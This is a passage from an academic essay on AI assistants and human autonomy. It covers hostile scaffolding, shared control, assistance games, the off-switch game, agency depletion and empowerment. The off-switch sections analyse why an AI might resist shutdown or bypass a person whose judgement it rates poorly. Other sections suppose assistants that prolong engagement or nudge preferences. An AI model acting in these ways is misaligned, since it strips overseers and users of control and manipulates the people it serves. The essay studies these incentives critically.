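Wheeler therefore recommends that designers sometimes keep AI noticeable. If a tool has to be invisible in use to extend a mind, he is in effect recommending against extending minds with that kind of AI. His model is a spoken direction from a map application, which gets a driver's attention without interrupting her driving and which she can question. He contrasts this with the background music that the Muzak Corporation piped into American workplaces, which was calm when workers were energetic and livelier when they tired. The company intended workers to hear the music without listening to it.

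Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that a tool has to go unnoticed in use to become part of a mind. If they are right, Wheeler's design advice can still be sound, but an assistant that follows it could attract Ruth's attention and still be part of her mind.

For Ruth, the second sense of transparency may matter more. Wheeler expects tools that people talk to in ordinary language to stay visible, and Ruth knows that the assistant wrote the comparison of the two builders. But she doesn't know why it ranked one above the other. Noticing the assistant gives her a chance to check the ranking, but to check it well she would need some access to how the assistant reached it. She might also want to know who gains from the ranking. Employers paid for Muzak because they wanted steady output, and a worker who noticed the music could not have learnt that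 by listening more carefully.

### Supports that serve someone else

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett use "scaffolding" for any outside structure that changes what a task demands of someone's thinking. A month planner, for example, lets its owner find two free days at a glance instead of searching through a bag of notes. This scaffolding is benign because it serves her interests. Hostile scaffolding serves someone else's interests by undermining those of the person doing the task. It works through the same abilities that make a planner useful, so being good at using tools isn't enough to protect people from it.

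Timms and Spurrett add that scaffolding is hostile only if whoever benefits is "in the loop", meaning that they influence where the structure goes or what it is like. Suppose a man wastes so much time on a scheduling tool that a competitor overtakes him. The tool is hostile scaffolding if the competitor recommended it in the hope that it would slow him down, but not if she had nothing to do with it.

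Their main example is the casino, where they examine the task of deciding whether to keep playing. A gambler may have come for fun and expect to lose some money, but she still has to decide from time to time whether she has had enough. Each time she keeps playing, the casino can expect to gain.

The machines change how she makes that decision. On an old mechanical slot machine, the reels were a fair guide to the odds, and a near miss really was close to a win. In later machines, a random number generator chooses the result and the reels display it. Designers assign far more of the generator's possible results to blanks and low-paying symbols than the visible reels suggest, so the chances of winning look better than they are. Timms and Spurrett quote a 1984 patent that states this aim. The method also produces frequent near misses, and many studies have found that these prolong play.

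Timms and Spurrett report that addiction develops much faster with machine gambling than with other forms, and that machines now account for most cases of gambling addiction. Casinos record every bet, the pace of play and the timing of breaks. In 2005 the casino operator Harrah's planned a system to predict how much each player could lose before stopping. Shortly before that point, a "Luck Ambassador" would arrive with vouchers. Players disliked the interruption, and casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits directly to the machine. This supports Wheeler's worry, since players objected to the intervention they could see.

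The casino clearly benefits, because its revenue from gambling machines depends on how long and how fast people play. Most players play voluntarily, but Timms and Spurrett point out that nobody who isn't addicted has an interest in becoming addicted.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny had expected little manipulation of this kind through shared resources. Falsifying the maps of an underground railway to mislead one passenger would be expensive and bring little return, and other people using the same map could point out the mistake. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino doesn't need to single out one victim, because it controls the whole setting and can profit from anyone who walks in. Phones make similar control possible elsewhere, since the companies behind many apps earn more the longer people use them and can record what each person does. A personal assistant is even less like the map, because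 it writes its answers for Ruth alone and no one else sees them to point out a mistake.

### When the owner gains from longer use

The same pattern could arise with an AI assistant. Suppose Ruth's assistant is free and its developer earns money from advertising, so longer conversations bring in more. The developer trains the assistant partly on how long people keep talking to it. Every evening Ruth asks whether she has finished for the day. The assistant tells her she has, and offers to start on tomorrow's grant report.

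Each offer is sensible, and Ruth is often glad of it. But she now works until the assistant stops making offers, instead of stopping at the end of her list as she used to. After some months she no longer keeps a list, so she has no other way to tell whether the day's work is done. She sees more advertisements and goes home later, with less of the evening left for anything else. The assistant has changed how she decides when to stop, she has come to depend on it for that decision, and the developer makes money from the change.

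Timms and Spurrett's definition can apply even if nobody at the company wanted Ruth to work longer hours. It is enough that the company influenced the design, which it did by choosing to reward long conversations. Whether the definition applies also depends on how the company makes its money. If Ruth paid a fixed monthly fee, every extra hour would use the company's computing power and bring in nothing directly. The company would then have less reason to keep her talking, though it would still gain if she became unable to cancel. She can't tell from the assistant's answers which of these incentives the company has.

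### Mind invasion

In the casino and in Ruth's long evenings, a company profits from a particular decision. Influence can also be deeper and more diffuse. Slaby (2016), in *Mind Invasion*, criticises what he calls the "user/resource model", in which a person who already knows what she wants picks up a tool to get it. He asks us to imagine an intern at a large company. At first she finds the office strange. Everyone displays enthusiasm and works long hours, and the relaxed chat with senior managers leaves little room for disagreement. A few years later all this comes easily to her, and she doesn't notice how much she has absorbed until a new intern arrives.

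Slaby calls such a change "mind invasion" when it goes noticeably against what the person was like before and harms her flourishing in the long run. The workplace trained her feelings to suit its own purposes, rather than serving as a tool she chose for managing them, and so pursuing those purposes came to seem natural.

Timms and Spurrett regard hostile scaffolding as a narrower idea than Slaby's, since it concerns harm to one agent that benefits another, while Slaby is interested in whole social settings. An AI assistant could contribute to either. Suppose everyone at Ruth's charity uses one to answer emails within minutes. A new deputy may soon feel that an hour's delay is rude and start checking his messages at dinner. The developer may have done nothing to cause this, and Ruth may never have intended it. Understanding the change in the deputy would require looking at the office's habits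 as well as the software.

### The owner's goals

If the assistant is outside Ruth's mind, only her autonomy is at stake. The assistant may be autonomous in the engineers' sense, but it has no life to govern. The developer has legitimate interests, such as earning enough to run the service, but these give it no claim on how Ruth spends her evenings. Aligning the assistant therefore means making its objective, and the developer's use of it, fit the interests of the person who relies on it.

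An assistant that keeps Ruth at her desk may be doing what its developer intended, so checking only whether it follows those intentions would miss part of the problem. Someone also has to examine the developer's goals, including what the developer measures, what it rewards in training and how it earns money.

Looking for harmful features one at a time isn't enough, as the history of slot machines shows. Timms and Spurrett describe a dispute in Nevada over machines that showed near misses several times more often than chance would. The dispute ended in a ban on some ways of fabricating near misses, but the way designers matched results to reels still produced misleading ones. Casinos still earned more from longer play. A rule against one manipulative feature of AI assistants could fail in the same way if developers still profited from the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

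Someone who thinks the assistant is part of Ruth's mind can make the same demands of its developer. Timms and Spurrett are sympathetic to extended cognition, and they say they are interested in scaffolding wherever the mind's boundaries lie. But the developer is harder to forget when we treat the assistant as outside the mind than when we compare a faulty assistant to an illness.

### Supports with mixed interests

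Nearly everything that helps people think also serves someone else. Schools prepare children for employers and governments, and change what children want before they are old enough to agree. A language helps the people who speak it, but also spreads the influence of its original speakers. Spurrett, Colombetti and Sutton (2025), in their *Introduction* to a collection on harms of this kind, accept that outside structures do a great deal of good for our mental lives. If serving several interests were enough to make a support hostile, almost every support would be hostile.

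Timms and Spurrett's definition is narrower because it requires the other party to gain by undermining the user's interests. An employer benefits when a school teaches a child to read, but so does the child. The casino's extra takings are the player's losses. One test for a mixed case is whether the owner would gain less if the harm stopped. If Ruth went home at six and the developer earned less as a result, its gain depended on keeping her late. If it earned just as much, bad design might explain the long evenings.

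The test requires some idea of Ruth's interests. Timms and Spurrett suggest either defending a view of the person's interests overall or, more simply, asking whether the support helps her succeed at the task in hand. On the simpler approach, the verdict on Ruth's assistant can vary by task. It can be benign when it drafts her letters and hostile when she is deciding whether to stop work.

The simpler approach works less well when the support changes what the person wants, as it does for Slaby's intern. Her earlier wishes can't be the whole standard, since good schools also change what people want. Slaby thinks we should ask whether the people affected would endorse the arrangement on reflection, and whether they have enough say in how it develops. Schooling can meet this standard when it teaches pupils to criticise both what they learn and the school itself. The standard is harder to apply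 to an assistant that has influenced the opinions Ruth would use to judge it.

Hostile scaffolding doesn't always wrong the person it works against. *Away from Home*, a paper on sports crowds, treats home fans' hostility towards visiting players as an example. Tennis players have called such crowds hurtful and disrespectful, while footballers often praise them. Unlike a footballer at an away match, who knows that the crowd wants him to lose, Ruth thinks her assistant is on her side.

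## Person and machine as a team with a shared task

Researchers in robotics and in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, usually assume that person and machine are on the same side. They treat the two as a team with a job, such as landing an aircraft or picking up a cup, and judge the team by how well it does that job. These researchers would ask whether Ruth and her assistant choose good builders and get the charity's letters out on time, rather than whether the two share a mind.

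### From symbiosis to joint systems

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described such a partnership in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, before anyone could build it. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can do without the other. He based his case partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957. He had spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he had often chosen problems by how much clerical work they involved.

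Licklider wanted computers to take over this work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results. He contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate completely, where people did the leftover jobs and were "there more to help than to be helped". In *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, Smart (2017) describes similar modern systems, in which people's contributions form part of a machine's thinking. Licklider didn't expect his division of labour to last for ever. He thought people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does.

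Ruth's day only partly fits his division. She sets the goal when she asks for a comparison of two builders. But when she drops her plan for a degree after reading the assistant's summary of her week, the assistant has helped set a goal.

From the 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods developed the idea of a "joint cognitive system". They studied how well people and machines together keep a situation under control, and paid less attention to what goes on inside either. The analyst sets the boundary of such a system according to what they want to explain. A study of how Ruth chooses a builder could treat her and her assistant as one joint system, while a study of the charity's bookings might have to include her deputy and the booking software. This avoids the dispute about where her mind ends, but the boundary doesn't show whose life the system affects.

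### Levels and stages of automation

A designer who treats the person and machine as a team has to decide how much of the job to give the machine. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale with ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer recommends one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting or informing the person.

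A single scale is too crude for most jobs because a machine can do much of one part and little of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, let the level of automation vary across four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When Ruth pastes in two quotes, she acquires the information herself. The assistant does nearly all the analysis and recommends a choice, and Ruth hires the builder. If the assistant gathered the quotes but left her to compare them, it would automate a different stage and leave her with much more of the judgement.

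Parasuraman and colleagues hold that automation changes what people do, as well as taking work away from them. They want designers to consider mainly how it affects a person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then factors such as reliability and the consequences of mistakes. So even in this tradition, Ruth's skill at reading quotes matters as well as the immediate result, though chiefly because the team may need that skill when the assistant fails.

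The model may be more useful for description than for prediction. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems designers of real systems face.

The right level can also change during a job. In adaptive automation, the system adjusts its share of the work, for example by taking over routine tasks when the operator is overloaded. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the history of this idea along with methods for classifying an operator's state. Ruth's assistant might answer simple emails by itself on her busiest days. That could be a relief, but she would be handing over decisions when she was least able to notice a bad one. It would also matter whether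 she or the developer had set the rule for these handovers.

### Who depends on whom

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) argue that even flexible allocation of tasks misses much of what makes a team work. Designers who assign each task to one party leave out the coordination between tasks. They also find it hard to know what to adjust and when, because reassigning one task can affect the rest of the work in ways they didn't foresee. Johnson and colleagues propose that designers instead ask who depends on whom, and for what.

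Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The person can't see the way, so he depends on the dog to steer him round obstacles. The dog doesn't know where he wants to go, so it depends on him for directions. That second need arose only when they began to work together, and a designer who had only assigned "navigation" to the dog would have overlooked it.

Johnson and colleagues call a dependency hard if the joint activity can't go ahead unless it is met, and soft if meeting it makes the activity go better. Ruth could choose a builder unaided, so her need for the assistant's comparison of quotes is soft. Using the assistant creates further needs. The assistant can't take into account the builder who let her down last year unless she mentions him, and she can't judge the ranking unless she knows which costs the quotes left out. Neither need appears in a plan that gives the comparison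 to the assistant and the decision to Ruth.

Johnson and colleagues recommend three properties to support these relationships. Each party should be able to see what matters about the other's state and plans (observability), predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability). On this approach, aligning a team requires these properties as well as a common goal. Ruth and the assistant could both want a sound roof at a fair price and still fail because each expected the other to check the builder's insurance.

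### Control by averaging

Some jobs don't divide into separate tasks at all, because person and machine act on the same thing at the same moment. A driver and a steering system can take turns at the wheel, which engineers call traded control, or both can steer at once, which they call shared control. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, debate the pitfalls of the two. The simplest way to share is to take a weighted average:

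u = (1 − α)h + αr

Here h is the person's command, r is the machine's, and u is the command the vehicle carries out. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the machine's share of control over the steering, so at 0 the person has full control and at 1 the machine does.

Suppose a car is approaching a fallen tree. The driver steers 10° to the left, the machine steers 20° to the right, and α is 0.7. With left as negative and right as positive:

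u = 0.3 × (−10°) + 0.7 × 20° = −3° + 14° = +11°

The car turns 11° to the right, which matches neither plan. If the tree blocks everything from 8° left to 15° right, either plan alone would have missed it, but the weighted average hits it. A small change in α wouldn't help, since the car hits the tree for any value between about 0.07 and 0.83. The driver's 30 per cent share also makes it hard for her to overrule the machine. If the machine kept to its plan, she would have to steer 80° left to make the car go 10° left.

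Averaging works much better when both parties have the same goal and differ slightly, as when a machine steadies a shaky hand. It fails when there are two good options with a bad one between them. The same can happen in writing. If Ruth wants to refuse a donor's conditions and her assistant recommends accepting them, a letter halfway between the two would serve neither purpose.

Many systems set α according to the estimated confidence in a prediction of the person's goal. One method calculates confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the nearest possible target and D is a cut-off distance beyond which confidence is zero. If a system used this confidence as α, with a cut-off of 50 centimetres, α would be 0.7 for a robot hand 15 centimetres from a cup. It would be the same even if the person were reaching past the cup for something else.

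In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) tested how different values of α feel. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards a can. The machine had the correct target and always aimed straight at it. As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less in control. Across all the runs, a stronger feeling of control tended to go with a longer path (a correlation of 0.52). But some runs with a high α combined a nearly direct path with a better than neutral score for control.

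Collier and colleagues suggest that a system could monitor one part of this feeling by measuring the angle between the person's command and the machine's action. In the car example that angle is 21°. In their experiment, larger angles generally went with lower scores for control. The participants lost this feeling even though the machine was right about the goal and the arm moved only while they pushed the joystick.

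When participants could set α themselves with a dial, their average setting was at or near 0.5 in just over half of the 192 trials. The dial started at 0.5, so they may simply have left it there. Still, they declined all help in fewer than 5 per cent of trials.

### Assistance towards an inferred goal

A machine can work out what a person is trying to do and help her do it, instead of averaging her command with its own. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot arm that does this. The arm begins with a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and a probability for each. The method assumes that people usually move efficiently towards what they want, so every joystick movement is evidence of the user's goal. Suppose a cup and a block start out equally likely, and the user pushes left, a movement three times as likely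 if she wants the cup. The probability that she wants the cup rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second such push raises it to 90.

The arm doesn't wait until it is sure. For each movement it could make, it estimates the remaining cost of reaching each goal, weights the costs by the goals' probabilities and adds them up:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q<sub>g</sub>(x, a, u)

In this formula, a is the arm's possible movement, u is now the user's input, x is the arm's position and b(g) is the probability of goal g. Q<sub>g</sub> is the expected cost if g is the real goal, and the arm tries to minimize the total. If the cup and the block are both straight ahead, moving forward helps with either, so the arm moves forward. If the arm is directly between them, no movement helps with both, so the arm leaves more to the user.

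Two of the method's assumptions matter for autonomy. It assumes that the person's goal is fixed and that she acts as if she had no assistance. Javdani and colleagues also had to make sure the arm learnt only from the user's input. If it had counted its own movements as evidence of her goal, each move towards the cup would have raised its estimated probability that she wanted the cup. An assistant that learns Ruth's preferences from letters it largely wrote itself could make the same mistake.

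In the experiment, ten people with experience in robotics used both goal inference and a blending method to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with goal inference and moved the joystick less. Yet they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, although the preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked feeling that the goal-inferring arm had a mind of its own. Some who liked goal inference let the arm do most of the work and only corrected its course, while those who preferred blending often pushed against it.

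A later experiment found the opposite preference. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) asked 23 able-bodied people to position a robot arm's fork above a bite of food. This was much harder than the earlier task because the joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Participants compared direct control, blending, goal inference and full automation. Each step up in automation made them feel less in control, but they ranked goal inference above blending. The blending system gave no help 69 per cent of the time because it could not identify the goal confidently enough, and it left people to turn the fork, which was the hardest part. People seem more willing to give up some control when they need help than when they could manage easily without it.

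That may not hold for everyone. Collier and colleagues cite a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries were on average more satisfied with manual control than with full automation, although automation took much less effort.

### What a better score leaves out

Full automation was the fastest method in the feeding experiment and the only one in which the algorithm, rather than the participant, chose the bite. One participant said it was quick and easy but "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". With the other methods, participants named a bite in advance and succeeded if they got it. They named none under full automation, so success didn't depend on getting the bite they wanted. A team can therefore improve its score by dropping the person's part of the task.

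If only the score counts, there may be no reason to keep the person in the team. Chai and Railton point to AlphaZero, a program that learnt chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it got better as they removed human input. That does no harm in chess, where the rules define what counts as winning. Ruth's assistant might also plan her evenings more efficiently if it stopped asking what she wanted to do, but part of the purpose of her evenings is that she decides how to spend them.

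Designers could respond by measuring whether people feel in control. A survey of 21 people at an American university suggests that this feeling depends heavily on who or what controls the machine. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine using four household robots. One was fully autonomous, one learnt from the user's demonstrations, a professional operated another remotely, and the user controlled the last. On a five-point scale, the estimated sense of control was about 0.9 points lower for the robot the user had taught than for the one the user controlled, about 1.9 points lower for the autonomous robot, and about 2.0 points lower for the one run by a professional.

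People who had taught the robot kept most of their sense of control even though it acted by itself. Yang and colleagues cite other researchers' view that more independence for a robot needn't mean less human control. But the robot Yang and colleagues described also let the user take over with a controller, so the result doesn't separate the effect of teaching the robot from the effect of being able to overrule it. Being in control mattered more to participants when the job was riskier, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

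None of these studies measured autonomy, which is different from feeling in control. Someone can feel in control while a machine corrects her without her noticing, like the player with the smart racket. Someone who sensibly hands over a dull job may feel little control and not mind. If a designer rewarded a machine only for making people feel in control, the result might be a machine whose help is harder to notice.

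### Putting the person's authority into the objective

Supporters of the team view can reply that these are faults in particular objectives. If Ruth's authority matters, designers can make it one of the team's goals, alongside speed and accuracy. Coactive design already requires predictability and the power to redirect.

How they include it makes a difference. The blending rule already gives the driver's wishes some weight, since its answer is the value of u that makes this sum as small as possible:

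(1 − α)(u − h)² + α(u − r)²

The first term penalizes departing from the driver's command, and the second penalizes departing from the machine's. Her command therefore carries weight, but the machine can depart from it to reduce the second penalty, and in the example it departs far enough to hit the tree. The goal-inferring arm of 2015 also penalized departing from the user's command, yet its users felt less in control than they did with blending.

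A designer could instead make some of the person's choices binding. The driver might choose which side of the tree to pass, and the machine might adjust the path only on that side. If she chose left, the car would go left, and the machine could still correct her if she steered too close to the tree. The two would depend on each other, because she sets the route and the machine makes the steering precise. Binding choices can cause harm when the person is wrong, for instance if the road on the left has collapsed, so the designer has to decide whether the machine may stop the car or only warn her.

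Assistants built on language models make it harder to say which choices should be binding. In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton observe that people still mostly set the goals of such agents, which are free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans. But people use agents partly because they can't specify every step in advance. Suppose Ruth's assistant is finding her a builder over the weekend and rules out every firm that hasn't replied within a day. That is a reasonable sub-goal, and the assistant achieves the goal Ruth set, but in doing so it excludes a small local firm that she would have liked to support.

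The three properties of coactive design suggest some remedies. The assistant could list the firms it had ruled out and why, and follow a rule never to book without asking. Ruth could put a firm back into consideration before anyone was committed. Reading the list would take some of the time she had saved, which would count only as a loss if the objective measured nothing but hours saved.

This reply is harder to apply to Ruth's plan for a degree. A team needs a task before anyone can assign roles or score the result, and that evening Ruth was deciding what her tasks should be. The assistant could have shown her how it estimated her free hours, and she could have corrected it. But whether the conversation went well would still depend on what she had reason to want, and we can't learn that from any measure of teamwork.

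## AI as an assistant that serves the person's goals

Most alignment research treats the person and the AI as two parties, where the AI's only job is to serve the person's goals. On this view, Ruth's assistant should have no aims apart from hers. But people can't write their goals down completely. For example, a designer who rewards a cleaning robot for picking up dirt may get a robot that dumps the dirt and picks it up again.

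### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an AI should learn a person's goals while it works for her, instead of receiving a finished list. Researchers now usually call their model an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the AI;
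- the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward for each combination of state and actions, which depends on a quantity θ that describes the person's goals;
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows θ. The AI starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. In Ruth's case, the state might include her inbox and the charity's bookings, and θ might specify how much extra she would pay for a builder who is considerate to tenants.

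Since the person and the robot share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Her θ is 0.51, but the robot helping her starts by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, because she slightly prefers them. A robot that expects her to act this way would learn only that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that she has almost no preference, it makes 50 of each, worth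 50. She loses 0.02 on her own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm would have misread her, because it assumed that its user acted as if she had no help.

The model is still in use. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) restates it and stresses that what the AI can learn from an action depends on everything the person might have done, including what she would have done with other goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) write that the usual methods of training language models on human preferences are special cases of the framework, in which the person acts only to give information about the reward, for instance by choosing the better of two answers.

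An assistance game is a poor model of Ruth's conversation about the degree. The person in the game knows their preferences, θ, from the start, whereas Ruth was trying to work out what she wanted. θ also stays fixed, so the model leaves out cases where the AI changes the person's preferences.

### Why an uncertain assistant would defer

An AI with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would leave its switch alone. The AI in their game has a plan and can carry it out without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the AI off. Being off is worth 0.

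Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering whether to book a builder. By its estimate, the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. If the assistant books at once, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8

If it asks Ruth, and she approves every good booking and stops every bad one, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0

The assistant does better by asking, even though it thinks the booking is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person judges perfectly, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

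The advantage of asking shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If the assistant gave the good outcome a probability of 0.95, booking at once would be worth 9.1 and asking would be worth 9.5. But designers can't make an AI as unsure as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which plans to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They find that this conflict gets worse as the AI has more actions to choose from.

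### When the person's judgement is poor

Ruth won't catch every bad booking. Suppose she approves all the good ones but stops bad ones only with probability q. Asking her is then worth:

6 − 3.2(1 − q)

If she catches half of the bad bookings, asking is worth 4.4. If she approves everything, q is 0 and asking is worth 2.8, the same as booking without asking her. She still has an off switch, but it no longer protects her. If answering also takes her time, the assistant would estimate that it serves her better by not asking.

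She may also stop good bookings. If she wrongly stops 30 per cent of those and catches half of the bad ones, asking her is worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 × (−8) = 2.6. This is less than 2.8, so the assistant has a reason to bypass her for her own benefit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases, such as a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool by himself, which shouldn't offer him an off switch. But an AI that underestimated Ruth's judgement would treat her like the toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also considers people whose reasoning is limited, and finds that an AI will leave their off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

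The protection therefore depends on Ruth's judgement, and she judges the assistant's plans mostly by what it tells her about them. This does no harm in the model, because raising q from 0 to 1 adds 3.2 to the reward they share, so the assistant benefits from explaining its plans clearly and honestly.

A real developer can't measure what is good for Ruth and may train the assistant on her approval instead, which reverses the incentive. She approves 60 per cent of the bookings when she judges perfectly and all of them when she stops checking, so an assistant that learnt from her approvals would get more approval as she became less careful. How often people actually approve an AI's errors has to be tested by experiment.

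### How a faithful assistant could use up a person's agency

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose agency even if AI does exactly what they intend. By "agency" they mean the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being, which is broader than the capacity to form intentions and act on them.

Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI someone consults all day will influence what she wants, just as biology, upbringing and other people do. Suppose the AI aims to recommend whatever she will judge to fit her intentions. It can do this by solving her problems, or by making her wants simpler and more predictable, which may be easier. She may not notice, because people can still feel in control after they have lost it. The researchers conclude that such systems will tend to narrow what people want, even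 if the systems have no hidden aims and do not seek power for themselves.

As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose scoring the person's agency separately from the AI's other objectives. The score adds up the value of the goals open to her, adjusted for her ability to reach them. Suppose Ruth's career at the charity and her degree each count for 5. The assistant's advice raises the career to 9 and lowers the degree to 2, so the total rises from 10 to 11 even though the degree has lost more than half its value. To prevent this, they multiply the value of any goal that has fallen by a penalty factor. With a factor of 0.25, the new total is 9 + 0.5 = 9.5, which is below the original 10, so the advice counts as a loss.

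Simulations of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options support the argument. In the simplest one, the options give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with probabilities of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent respectively. Each is worth 1 on average, and the person picks at random. An AI that learns the options' values by watching her should rate them equally. But its estimates vary with her luck, and over ten runs it ranked the third option highest 31 per cent of the time and the fourth only 18 per cent.

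In a later simulation, the value the person places on each option also changes at random, and she still chooses most of the options. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the option it estimates she values most and raises that option's value to her by only 1/200 the size of the random changes. After 10,000 rounds, she almost always chooses that option.

Such a small nudge can matter because a steady push accumulates, while random pushes largely cancel out. If each random push is one unit up or down, 10,000 of them typically move a value about 100 units from its starting point. A constant push of 0.005 units at each step adds 50 units over the same period. The simulated AI keeps pushing whichever option is already ahead.

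The simulation doesn't establish the main claim, however. Mitelut and colleagues set out to show that an AI faithful to people's intentions will come to change those intentions, but they wrote the nudge into the program instead of having the simulated AI discover that nudging is effective. The simulation does show that if an assistant's recommendations make people value the recommended things a little more, repetition can remove variety even when the assistant is truthful and knows exactly what they value.

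The claim is more plausible for an assistant trained to win approval than for an ideal player of the assistance game. The first could gain a great deal by changing what Ruth wants, whereas the second gains nothing, because θ is fixed and the reward still depends on it. Mitelut and colleagues define an intent-aligned system by its estimate of how a person would evaluate its actions, so their argument applies most directly to systems trained on people's judgements.

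It is also unclear whether the simulated person has lost anything. The four options were equally good on average, and by the end she gets more reward than she would without the AI. Someone who tries four sports and settles on tennis has narrowed her life in a similar way. Ruth's case looks worse because she wanted the degree for its own sake and might have resisted if she had seen how the wish was fading. Counting the options each woman still uses would not distinguish Ruth from the tennis player.

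Mitelut and colleagues argue that an assistant faithful to people's intentions may not protect their freedom, even if they intend to keep it, because people often fail to notice a loss of agency and so wouldn't penalise an AI for causing it. They therefore want AI systems to take on more and more of the work of judging how an action affects people's agency. But an assistant that decided which of Ruth's options were worth protecting would be making a large decision about her life. Mitelut and colleagues also admit that predicting the effects on everyone may be computationally impossible. As a practical starting point, they suggest checking an AI's recommendations against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

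### Empowerment, measured in bits

Some researchers try to protect people's options without deciding which ones matter. They have the AI increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much her own actions can influence what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the greatest possible mutual information between a person's actions, A, and a later state of the world, S′:

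E = max I(A; S′)

Mutual information is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose her actions.

Suppose Ruth steps into a lift with four buttons. If each button takes her to a different floor, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If three of the buttons lead to the ground floor and one leads to the top, she can reach only two floors and has 1 bit. If the lift takes her to one of the four floors at random whatever she presses, she has 0 bits, because her choice doesn't affect where she arrives.

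Computing the maximum is difficult in realistic settings, so recent work mostly uses "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information for the actions the person is likely to take. By this measure, Ruth would score 0 bits if she always pressed the button for the third floor, even if the lift worked perfectly.

An AI can try to raise a person's empowerment or effective empowerment without knowing the person's goals. According to Ellis and colleagues, Yuqing Du and colleagues applied this idea to AI assistance in 2020, with an algorithm that estimates a person's empowerment from randomly simulated futures. In 2024, Vivek Myers and colleagues adopted effective empowerment, which an AI can learn to estimate on a larger scale. This earlier research mostly used simple grid worlds and video games.

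### Training a language model to stop at the decision

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. When the next words of a program are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over how it turns out. They therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

They teach the assistant where to stop by taking a finished program, cutting it off at a random place and having a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stays above a cut-off. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of about 0.84, and all four about 0.42. With a cut-off of 0.8, close to the one in the simulations, the assistant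 learns to stop after the third word. A similar assistant for letters might write "Thank you for your offer of" and leave Ruth to accept or decline.

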